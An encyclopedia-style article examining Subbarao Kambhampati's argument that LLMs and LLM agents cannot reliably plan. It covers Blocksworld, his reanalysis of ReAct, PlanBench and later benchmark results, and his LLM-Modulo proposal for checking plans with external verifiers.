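# Subbarao Kambhampati's critique of LLM agents and "agentic AI"

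## Who Kambhampati is and what he says about LLM agents

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University. Since the 1980s he has worked on automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. According to his curriculum vitae (Kambhampati 2024), he received his doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1989, joined Arizona State in 1991, and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, from 2016 to 2018. His papers from the early 1990s are about repairing and reusing old plans, and many later ones are about explaining a machine's plans to the people who work with it. He also comments on AI in lectures, interviews and long social media posts that he calls "Sunday Harangues", of which he counted sixteen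 for 2024 on his Bluesky account (Kambhampati 2025).

Many of those comments concern what large language models (LLMs), systems trained to predict text, can do without help. His group began testing LLMs on planning problems in the summer of 2022, with GPT-3. Since then, the industry has built LLM agents, programs in which an LLM chooses actions, receives the results and continues. The industry calls such systems "agentic AI".

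An LLM agent runs in a loop. A program gives the LLM a task and a list of software tools, such as a web search and a booking system. The LLM writes a call to one of the tools, and ordinary code runs the call and adds the result to the text the LLM reads next. This repeats until the LLM reports that the task is finished. MIT News' *What is agentic AI today* (2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 35 percent of businesses had already deployed AI agents and another 44 percent planned to do so soon.

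The basic loop does not determine, before the first call runs, whether the whole series of calls will achieve what the user wants. Kambhampati's objection starts with this omission and depends on a fairly strict definition of a plan.

### What planning means, with three blocks

Planning researchers describe a situation as a state, the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can be performed, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. An action *a* is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and performing it produces the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) is the set of facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) is the set that it makes true. A goal is a set of facts that someone wants to be true at the end. An executable plan is a list of actions in which each action is possible when its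 turn comes and the last one produces a state that meets the goal.

Under this definition, a plan is easy to check by applying its actions one at a time and updating the state, but finding one can be very hard. In *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, Kambhampati reminded his audience that planning is PSPACE-complete even in this bare form. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

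The standard toy example is Blocksworld, a table with some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a talk of 26 April 2024, Kambhampati (2024) set out the rules as he gives them to LLMs. There are four actions: pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put down the held block, and stack the held block on another block. The hand can take a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. A block must also be clear before another can be stacked on it.

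Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal has two parts, putting A on B and putting B on C.

The obvious approach, achieving one part of the goal and then the other, fails in either order. If the hand starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and stacks A on B. B then has to go on C, but the hand can't free B without taking A off again. If the hand starts with B on C, it can stack them at once, since both are clear. But C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three, and the hand must dismantle the tower to reach it. Planning researchers use the term subgoal interaction for cases where achieving one part of a goal undoes or blocks another, and they call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly.

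A plan that works has six actions:

| Step | Action | Why the action is possible | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear and the hand is empty | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and the hand is empty | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | C is clear | B on C, A on the table |
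| 5 | Pick up A | A has been clear since step 1 | A in the hand, B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | B is clear | A on B, B on C |

Steps 1 and 2 prepare for dealing with A, but the plan deals with B first. Someone who knows all four actions perfectly can still miss this ordering.

In the April talk, Kambhampati said that LLMs "seem to fall flat" on this puzzle. For the July tutorial, he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same blocks and the same goal, but told it not to move C. The correct answer is that no plan exists, because C has to come off A before A can move. Kambhampati sorted the errors in GPT-4o's output under the labels "Hallucinating the Spec", "Hallucinating Physics" and "Hallucinating Goal". One puzzle given to one model proves little, and he used it as an illustration, with systematic tests elsewhere in the tutorial.

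### Knowing the actions and assembling the plan

Kambhampati first published the core of his argument in a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM. *Position*, a 2024 conference paper by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, gives the fullest version. They argue that to solve a planning problem, a system must have planning knowledge and assemble it into an executable plan that accounts for interactions among its parts. Planning knowledge covers which actions exist, what they require and change, what the usual recipes are, and how similar cases went.

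Kambhampati and his co-authors say that LLMs have a great deal of general knowledge about planning but can't assemble it into a plan that works. In their example, an LLM asked how to organise a wedding produces a sensible list (book a venue, send invitations, hire a caterer), because the web is full of such lists. The list looks like a plan, but nobody has checked that the caterer can work in that venue, or that the deposit for one leaves enough money for the other. A reader may fill in those details without noticing. Kambhampati and his co-authors think that many papers reporting planning abilities in LLMs mistook this kind of general knowledge for a working plan. Other papers, in their view, chose tasks where the parts of the goal hardly interact, or had a person correct the LLM's proposals until one worked, which meant the person did the assembling.

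Kambhampati attributes LLMs' strength at style and weakness at correctness to what he calls approximate retrieval. In the July tutorial, he explained that a database returns the records that match a query exactly, while a search engine returns stored documents that resemble it. An LLM returns the most likely continuation of the query, which may match nothing anyone has ever written. This makes LLMs inventive, but it is also why he calls them approximate knowledge sources, since their knowledge is broad and often right but no given answer is guaranteed to be correct. He argues that a system can learn style from the distribution of text because style is a property of the whole body of text, whereas correctness is a property of each answer. His group's main evidence for retrieval is that GPT-4's scores fell sharply when they disguised the names in Blocksworld but left the logic unchanged.

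Kambhampati and colleagues also give a weaker argument, based on principle. An LLM spends the same amount of time on each token (a word or piece of a word), no matter how hard the question is. A correct procedure for checking whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements may have to run forever, yet an LLM answers yes or no as quickly as it answers any other question. They conclude that it can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. This argument works well against a one-word answer, but much less well against a model that first writes thousands of words of intermediate text, since each token brings another round of computation and later rounds can build on earlier ones. They anticipated this objection and answered in a footnote that prompting or training a model to go step by step changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That is fair, but it leaves open whether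 the changed system can plan.

### From the plan to the agent

The 2024 paper discusses agents in only two short passages. In the introduction, after raising doubts about planning, Kambhampati and his co-authors write that the rush into agentic LLMs should worry people because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". In the second passage, they argue that enthusiasts are confusing "acting" with "planning". An LLM can call outside services, since a call is just text in the right format, but being able to perform each action doesn't show where the series of actions will lead. In the Blocksworld example, all four moves are legal even though the hand puts A on B too early.

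The argument makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that LLMs are bad at producing executable plans. This claim is about particular systems, mostly GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so newer systems can overturn it. The second is that nothing guarantees the plans LLMs produce, and this doesn't depend on their success rate. If a system is right 99 times in 100, its user still can't know which plan is wrong unless something checks them. The abstract of a talk at the University of Notre Dame, ThinkND's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, makes a similar point when it credits LLMs with answers to all sorts of queries "but with nary a guarantee".

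In the July tutorial, Kambhampati distinguished environments by whether the agent can get stuck. He calls an environment ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other. There, he said, you can "blunder on". Planning matters most where some steps can't be undone. This distinction is his answer to the natural objection that people act without guarantees all the time, and that an agent can recover from mistakes as they do if it looks at the result of each action. Nobody proves a holiday itinerary correct before leaving home, for example, and if the first restaurant is shut they find another. The distinction seems to be the most useful part of his case for anyone deciding where to use an agent.

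Every move in Blocksworld can be reversed, so an agent that keeps trying can always return to the start, and a bad order only wastes moves. An agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Kambhampati also warned about testing agents in simulators with a reset button, where they may never encounter the irreversible steps of the real task. On this view, the danger of an agent acting without a plan depends heavily on where it works, and the sentence about "unpleasant consequences" is too broad.

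### His quarrel with the pessimists

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning* (2024) also criticizes "unwarranted pessimism" about LLMs. Kambhampati and his co-authors see it in researchers who use LLMs only to translate a problem from English into a formal language and then give it to a conventional planning program. They say this treats LLMs as "glorified translators".

Conventional planners guarantee their results, but only for problems that someone has written in a formal language, with every action and effect spelled out. Writing these descriptions was the bottleneck for decades because engineers had to interview experts to produce them. An LLM can now give a rough description of the actions in almost any field. In the 2023 essay, Kambhampati asked how one would plan with the help of "some doddering know-it-all" ready to supply any kind of knowledge. His answer is to have people vet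 the LLM's description of the task once, after which reliable programs use it to make or test plans. The LLM can also propose plans, which outside verifiers accept or send back. He calls this design LLM-Modulo.

Kambhampati objects to relying on the LLM alone for the decision. This position is narrower than "LLMs are useless for planning", which is how a reader might take the slogan.

### What he said about agents in talks and interviews

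Kambhampati went further in talks than in print. His talk of 26 April 2024 included a slide headed "Acting vs. Planning: The Agentic LLM Goldrush", which he showed again, almost unchanged, in the July tutorial. He wrote on the slide that LLMs can call outside services but can't be expected to plan the orchestration, meaning the choice and order of the calls. In the agent frameworks of the day, he argued, people made those decisions and wrote them down in English instead of code. He compared the result to "L2/L3 rather than L5 automation", referring to the levels of self-driving cars. At levels 2 and 3 a human driver has to supervise or stand ready, and at level 5 the car needs no driver.

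This claim is about products, which can change. He cited a June 2023 survey of LLM agents, and his description doesn't cover a framework that lets the LLM pick its own sequence of calls. On the same slide, he warned separately that letting LLMs make their own "plans" for calling services would be "rife with safety concerns", and he compared it to "having a gun lying around in a home with a toddler". In that comparison, the danger is that the actor can pull a trigger without foreseeing what follows, even if it doesn't want anything bad.

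In interviews from this period, he talks more about checking than about agents. "LLMs can only guess, they cannot verify," he told Analytics India Magazine in an interview published by April 2024. That summer he spoke to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode description, *LLMs don't reason, they memorize* (29 July 2024), summarises his view that LLMs cannot guarantee correct outputs and says he advocates hybrid systems with external verification.

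He recorded a second conversation with the podcast in December 2024, which came out on 23 January 2025 as *Do o1 models search?* (2025). It is mainly about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, an LLM trained to write long intermediate text before it answers. Kambhampati and the host, Tim Scarfe, also discuss autonomous systems and systems with a human in the loop. The episode notes, which are in the programme's words, describe a "critical distinction" between AI as an amplifier of human intelligence and AI as an autonomous decision-maker, and use the term "fractal intelligence" for models that work brilliantly at times and fail unpredictably at others. The distinction fits what he had been saying since April, because an unpredictable failure does little harm when a person reads the output first and much more when a program has already acted on it.

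During 2025, apart from a joke in January about the excitement over agents, his lectures moved towards reasoning models. The Translational AI Center's *From LLMs To LRMs* (2025), the announcement of a talk at Iowa State University on 25 March, said he would address misconceptions about the correctness of these models and about whether the text they generate before answering represents true reasoning. Harvey Mudd College's *(How) Do LLMs Reason?* (2025), the abstract for a talk on 5 September, still describes factuality and planning as the "Achilles heel" of ordinary LLMs, and treats reasoning models as a separate development that needs its own explanation.

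## The ReAct experiment and the claim that agent frameworks rename old problems

Kambhampati's group extended the argument to agents by testing ReAct, a prompting method that many later agent frameworks adopted. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had an LLM alternate between actions and short written "thoughts". If A is the set of actions an agent can take and L is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent chooses each step from A ∪ L. An action affects the environment and returns an observation, while a thought is only added to the text that the LLM reads before its next choice.

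### One household task

AlfWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and gets a sentence or two back. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere; doing so after cleaning it, heating it or cooling it; examining an object under a lamp; and putting two objects in the same place. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the player has to go to each one to learn what is there.

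Suppose the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The agent begins with a thought that splits the task into finding a lettuce, cleaning it in the sink and putting it on the table. Another thought lists likely places to look, starting with the fridge. The agent opens the fridge and sees a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table and sees a lettuce. It writes that it must take the lettuce, and takes it. It writes that the sink comes next, then goes there and cleans the lettuce. After one more thought, it carries the lettuce back to the table.

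Yao and colleagues wrote the thoughts in this run themselves. The run is a worked example from their prompts, each of which has two examples of the same type of task that the LLM has to solve. The LLM gets a new house and a new object and continues the pattern. In a game about a clean knife, its first thought repeated the lettuce sentence almost word for word, with "knife" in place of "lettuce" and "countertop" in place of "diningtable".

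With Google's LLM PaLM-540B, the best of six such prompts solved 71 percent of 134 unseen games, and the six averaged 57 percent. The best prompt with the thoughts deleted from its examples solved 45 percent. An older agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each task type solved 37 percent. Yao and colleagues attributed the improvement to the thoughts, because without them the LLM failed to split up the goal or lost track of the state of the house. They also called the method "robust to prompt selections", although they varied the six prompts only by reshuffling examples of the matching task type.

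### What the Arizona State group changed

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) keeps the ReAct code and rewrites the examples. It tests whether the position or content of the thoughts matters, and how closely the examples have to match the task.

The researchers tested the position of the thoughts by merging all the thoughts in an example into one at the start. They tested the content by replacing each thought with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and, in other prompts, by reversing the order of the sentences or putting failed actions into the examples. They tested the match between the examples and the task by taking one or both examples from another task type, or by replacing the names of objects with synonyms. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all 134 games.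 To save money, they ran GPT-4 and Claude Opus on only 60, ten of each type.

| Success rate (%) | Standard ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | One example from another type | Both examples from another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 6.6 |

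Three of the four models did clearly better when the thoughts came first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ReAct works because it interleaves thoughts with actions. When both examples came from another task type, every model's performance fell sharply. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the examples, a form of the approximate retrieval that Kambhampati had described, and that the position and content of the thoughts had little to do with success. They also found that GPT-3.5-Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo 80 percent.

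### Does the conclusion hold?

Claude Opus's results fit it poorly. With placebo thoughts, its score fell from 56.6 percent (34 of 60 games) to 30 percent (18 games). The samples are small, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. (GPT-4's apparent gain from the placebo, from 14 games to 22, could well be chance.) Opus also scored 30 percent when the only thoughts in the examples explained past mistakes. The content of the thoughts evidently affected how well the best model in the test performed.

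Opus scored 53.3 percent when the examples contained failed actions and, judging by the prompt that the group later printed, no thoughts at all, so it did not necessarily need them. Useless thoughts seem to have hurt it more than missing ones did. This weakens the claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but it also offers little support for the view that the planning happens in them.

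The collapse with mismatched examples is far too large to be chance, but it may have happened because the LLM didn't know the game's commands. The prompt doesn't list them, so the LLM can learn their wording only from the examples. If it has to heat an egg and both examples only involve putting an object somewhere, it hasn't been shown the command for heating. According to the group's own list of swaps, the examples for five of the six task types no longer included a command the task needed. A person given the same two examples might plan perfectly well and still type something the game doesn't accept.

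Two smaller tests avoid this problem and are better evidence for the group's reading. In the first, GPT-3.5-Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to put two there, which requires no new command. Its success rate fell from 52 to 9 percent. In the second, the examples showed heating an object and then putting it down, but the task was only to put one down. The success rate fell from 18 percent to 0. Each test covers one model and one task type, so they support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

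The synonym test deserves less weight because the printed prompt contains a find-and-replace error. The replacement also changed letters inside other words, turning "open" into "oballpointpen" and "potato" into "saucepanato". The group took GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6 percent on this test as a sign that a trivial change in wording defeats the model.

### The journal version

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a revised version, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in May 2025. It added more models, an online shopping simulator called WebShop, and a comparison the first version lacked, using the same examples with no thoughts. A newer GPT-4 solved 70 percent of the AlfWorld games without thoughts and 26.7 percent with standard ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus did worse.

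The GPT-4 result is the most damaging to ReAct in either version, because a strong model solved fewer than half as many games with the method as without it. The result also complicates Kambhampati's larger case, since an LLM that solves 70 percent of unfamiliar household games after two examples can evidently put together a sequence of actions in this setting, even if it relies on those examples.

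The WebShop results add little because every model scored below 10 percent under every prompt, too close to zero to show which prompts work better. The original ReAct paper reported 40 percent. The group also added confidence intervals, but they are about as wide as one would expect from 100 games, whether the model played 134 or 60. For the 60-game runs, the margin around a score of 50 percent should be about 13 points, but the reported margin is about 10.

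A more serious problem is that much of the test measures whether a model's output has the right format. According to the appendices, GPT-4o scored zero on AlfWorld because it wrote explanations around its commands and the game rejected them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser because they wanted to treat all models alike. The Claude models also scored zero until the group added an instruction to give only one action at a time, but the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1 percent. The low baselines are further evidence of this problem. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) cites 78.4 percent for GPT-3 in the original ReAct work and reports 40 percent for gemma-2-9b-it, a much smaller model than GPT-4, with ReAct prompts.

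Kambhampati announced the journal version on Bluesky as a "critical evaluation and refutation of the reasoning claims of ReACT". "Refutation" is about right for the claim that interleaved thoughts generally improve an agent, but the experiments provide much less evidence about whether an LLM agent can plan.

### From examples to training

These models dated from 2023 and 2024, and their only information about the game's rules came from the prompt's two examples. Yao and colleagues had already trained a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters on 3,000 successful runs of a question-answering task, and it beat every prompting method they tried on a version with 62 billion. They suggested a further step of reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever leads a model to succeed at a task.

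Developers of the agents of 2025 and 2026 used reinforcement learning. Their models practise on many tasks with tools, and a reward for the outcome shapes both the actions and the text before them. Nobody has to write the thoughts by hand. As in ReAct, a thought does not change the environment, so it can increase the reward only through the actions that follow. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) formally analyses when reward alone leads a model to think before it acts, and presents evidence that LLMs meet the necessary conditions.

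The loop of thought, action and observation has survived this change. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri used ReAct-style agents to compare accuracy with computing cost on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later Google model. But the collapse in performance with mismatched examples doesn't carry over to an agent that learned to use its tools in training and needs no worked example of the task.

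Kambhampati answered this in March 2025, writing that methods such as post-training are "just compiling the verifier signal into the LLM". Something still has to tell good answers from bad ones, but it now does so during training. On this account, training can make an agent's guesses much better, but his point about guarantees still applies. He also wrote that month that if accuracy is all that matters, there is no obvious reason to keep the intermediate text "human-sounding", which extends the group's doubts about ReAct's thoughts to reasoning models.

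### Old problems under new names

Kambhampati also complains that agent frameworks present old problems as new ones. On 8 January 2025 he posted "2025 IS GOING TO BE A HUGE YEAR FOR AI AGENTS!!!" and recommended a "recently published" textbook on agents by Russell and Norvig. He added that readers could learn it all in "your neighborhood Intro #AI course". The book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is the field's standard textbook and has presented AI as the study of agents since its first edition in 1995.

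Tree of Thoughts, a method Yao and several of his ReAct co-authors introduced in 2023, is a good case for judging the complaint. They tested it on the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to reach 24 from four numbers. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The LLM proposes first steps and rates each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A program keeps the best five and asks the LLM for next steps from those. *Tree of Thoughts* calls this breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores all options at one depth before going deeper.

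A textbook search program generates every legal step and applies an exact test for the goal, so it finds a solution whenever one exists. In Tree of Thoughts, the LLM may never propose the right step or may rate it "impossible", and keeping only five candidates can also discard it. If LLMs can guess but not verify, as Kambhampati holds, then Tree of Thoughts is search in name only. The choice of puzzle helps his case, because four numbers allow at most 3,888 sequences of steps, and a short conventional program can try them all almost instantly.

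Still, the search helped. GPT-4 solved only 4 percent of these games when it followed a single line of reasoning, according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). Tree of Thoughts solved 45 percent when it kept one candidate at each step and 74 percent when it kept five. The method lacks the guarantee, but it gained 29 points by looking at more branches, so "without the substance" is too harsh.

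Researchers who work on multi-agent systems have a similar grievance. In Robohub's *AIhub coffee corner*, a discussion published in August 2025, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University said she had heard of a recent paper that "reinvented Contract Nets". In a Contract Net, a method from 1980, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcing agent awards the contract to a bidder. Kraus thought that LLM researchers could save time by reading the old papers and moving on to more interesting questions. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University went further and said that virtually all "agentic" systems are ordinary programs that chain several LLM calls together, with no more autonomy than other programs.

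The same researchers acknowledged that LLMs had changed things. Kraus was excited that they had solved the language problem for her, and Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech said that nobody in the older agents community had foreseen such powerful systems. The older work also hadn't left a finished technology for others to copy. AAAI (2025), the report of a panel that included Kambhampati, called it "unclear" how far the new wave of agents draws on earlier research, but also admitted that applications of that research had seemed "thin on the ground".

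One reason is that conventional planners need hand-written domain descriptions. AlfWorld's designers wrote one for their simulated house, and a conventional planner given that description and the position of every object could solve the lettuce task easily. A ReAct agent receives neither. It can guess that a lettuce is probably in the fridge or on a table, go and look, and continue from what it finds. It can do much the same in a web shop that nobody has described formally. This is an advance over the old methods, which the joke about the textbook leaves out.

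Kambhampati accepts the advantage, and LLM-Modulo relies on it. But when an agent starts work without a written description of its domain, its user has nothing to check the plan against before the first action.

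## Blocksworld tests and the cost of errors over many steps

Blocksworld, unlike an ordinary web shop, has a complete written description, so a program can check any plan for it without human judgment. Kambhampati's group used it for PlanBench, a suite of planning tests that includes 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The group has tested successive generations of LLMs on these problems, so his claims about planning come with scores from specific dates, and some of the claims have held up poorly over time.

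### Scores from 2024 and early 2025

Each problem has a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions and objects have misleading names but the logic is the same. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study by the group, Drew McDermott introduced this technique to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked in any domain. Renaming doesn't affect the performance of a conventional planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels, but it could greatly reduce that of an LLM that has absorbed Blocksworld solutions from its training text.

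In the 2024 tests, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3 percent of the ordinary problems and GPT-4o solved 35.5 percent. Neither solved any Mystery problems. Including an example in the prompt hardly helped, since the best Mystery score with one was GPT-4's 26 out of 600. The table gives the scores without an example.

| Model | Year of test | Blocksworld (of 600) | Mystery Blocksworld (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
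| GPT-4o | 2024 | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 587 | 317 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 582 | 256 |

The last two, both reasoning models, broke the pattern. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored nearly as well on both. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group's first note on o1, acknowledged the progress but concluded that the gains were not "general or robust".

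There was decent evidence for that verdict at the time. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, replaced the Mystery names with random strings, in case o1 had seen the old disguise in training, and its score fell to 37.3 percent. On 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6 percent. They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal that nothing could satisfy. The model recognised 27 of them and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. (For the rest it returned an empty plan with no explanation.)

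The group also criticized the cost of o1-preview, which was $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in either version, taking about an eighth of a second for each. But the price argument weakened within months, because R1 cost only $2.07 per hundred problems.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

PlanBench's small problems no longer separate the best models from conventional planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper first appeared in November 2025 as "The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models" and now includes a 2026 model. The test uses 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The LLMs had one attempt at each problem and no tools.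 A validation program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

| Problems solved | All domains (of 360) | All domains, disguised | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
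| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA, the planner usually used as a baseline in studies of LLM planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 planning competition. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems than before, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

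Corrêa and colleagues read the text Gemini writes before answering, which Google exposes, and found that it often identified four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four. If recognition explained the result, Gemini's score should have dropped mainly in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, even though it had originally solved more in the unrecognised group (141 against 104). Recall may still have helped in places, but it can't be the main explanation.

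Another 2026 comparison gave more mixed results. It appears in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, which La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 and later extended to newer models. They tested models on Mystery Blocksworld in three runs of 50 problems. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0 percent and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 100 percent when it wrote a formal description and passed it to a conventional planner, but the same help gave Gemini no measurable gain. An LLM graded each answer by comparing it with a reference, so it may have failed some valid plans. But the same LLM passed nearly all of Gemini's plans, so grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over 60 points. The results suggest that some current models plan well on disguised problems and others, at least as La Malfa and colleagues ran them, do not.

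Three claims that Kambhampati and colleagues made in 2024 are no longer true: that LLMs cannot generate executable plans on their own, that the choice of LLM makes little difference, and that LLMs solve almost no problems when the names in them are disguised. The last was the group's main evidence that LLMs retrieve plans rather than work them out.

The point about guarantees still holds, and the new test illustrates it. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues identified these failures by running a validator on every answer. LAMA also failed on many problems, but a conventional planner returns no plan when it fails, whereas an LLM can return a wrong one. Corrêa and colleagues state that LLM planning is not guaranteed to produce only valid plans, and that it uses orders of magnitude more energy.

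### Compiling the verifier into the model

Kambhampati's explanation, which he had posted in brief in March 2025, is that training moves part of the checker's work into the model. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) describe the mechanism in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* DeepSeek gave an ordinary LLM questions whose answers a program could check. The LLM wrote several attempts at each question, the program scored the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. If the questions were Blocksworld problems, the LLM might write a dozen plans, two of which worked. After training on those two, it might get three or four right in its next dozen. Kambhampati and his coauthors call this "train time LLM-Modulo", after his design in which outside verifiers test an LLM's proposals.

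A system can also use extra computing time after training to generate many candidate answers and choose one. A sound verifier guarantees that any answer it accepts is correct, but taking the most common answer gives no such guarantee.

On this account, the training works only if the LLM sometimes succeeds from the start, because otherwise the checker has nothing to select. Practice on problems of one size also stops helping as the problems grow, so developers have to repeat the process with larger ones. The paper describes the procedure as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval" and says reasoning models are best seen as better generators whose guesses still need an outside check.

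This fits o1's results well, because o1's score collapsed on plans longer than those in the standard test. It is harder to apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 134 disguised problems in the four domains it didn't identify. In July 2025 Kambhampati wrote that the right measure of difficulty for these models is "distributional distance", roughly how far a problem lies from the training data, rather than computational complexity. That may be true, but outsiders don't know what Google trained on, and without that information almost any score is compatible with the theory. If Gemini was trained on thousands of disguised planning problems, for example, the new ones were close to its training data.

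This account changes his claim that LLMs can't plan rather than saving it. He could have kept the original claim by arguing that reasoning models are not LLMs, and in October 2024 his group leaned toward this view of o1, whose workings OpenAI kept secret. R1 made that argument difficult because its design was public, and the 2025 paper says that post-training leaves the architecture the same as that of any other LLM. His remaining claim is that the models' planning ability came from verifiers used during training and doesn't guarantee correct plans. People also learn to plan by having their mistakes corrected, and nobody concludes from this that they are only retrieving plans.

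The word "retrieval" is also questionable. In the Blocksworld runs that Corrêa and colleagues inspected, Gemini often described unstacking every block onto the table and then building the goal from scratch, a general procedure that works for any number of blocks. Kambhampati's group would object that such text needn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They checked smaller models that other researchers had trained to imitate the written steps of search algorithms, and found that a significant fraction of the steps were invalid even where the final answer was right. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with a controlled study of whether the meaning of the intermediate text matters. The objection is fair, but it also makes errors in the text poor evidence that a model doesn't reason. The validated plans are better evidence of whether a model reasons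 than the intermediate text is.

Kambhampati (2026) returned to these subjects in July 2026 with *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning. He gave it at *Planning in The Era of Language Models*, a workshop organised by Katz, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), one of whom had co-written the strongest evidence against his 2024 position. The conference published the talk's title without an abstract. The title shows that verifiers were still central to his thinking, but it adds no new argument to the public record.

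### Does feedback after each step help?

All these tests require a complete plan up front. An agent acts, looks at the result and continues, which ought to make planning easier.

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, using 102 Blocksworld competition problems and one LLM, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. In the direct condition, the LLM wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the plan failed, the LLM started again without being told why. In the agentic condition, the LLM worked in a simulator, where it could list the possible actions, perform one, see the new state, and return to the start at any time. Both conditions allowed 180 seconds per problem.

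The agent solved 68 problems (66.7 percent) and the direct method solved 65 (63.7 percent). Fast Downward solved 87 in the same time. The agent used about 255,000 tokens for each problem it solved, 5.7 times as many as the direct method. It also stopped work on six problems after labeling them impossible, but the direct method found valid plans for four of them.

Göbel and colleagues call the agent's advantage modest, but with a single run per problem, a difference of three could easily be chance. Their explanation is that the simulator confirms only that an action was possible, not that it brought the goal closer, whereas a failing software test shows a coding agent what went wrong. In the three-block puzzle, for example, putting A on B too early is legal and achieves half the goal, so an agent judging its own progress would have good reason to count the move as a step forward.

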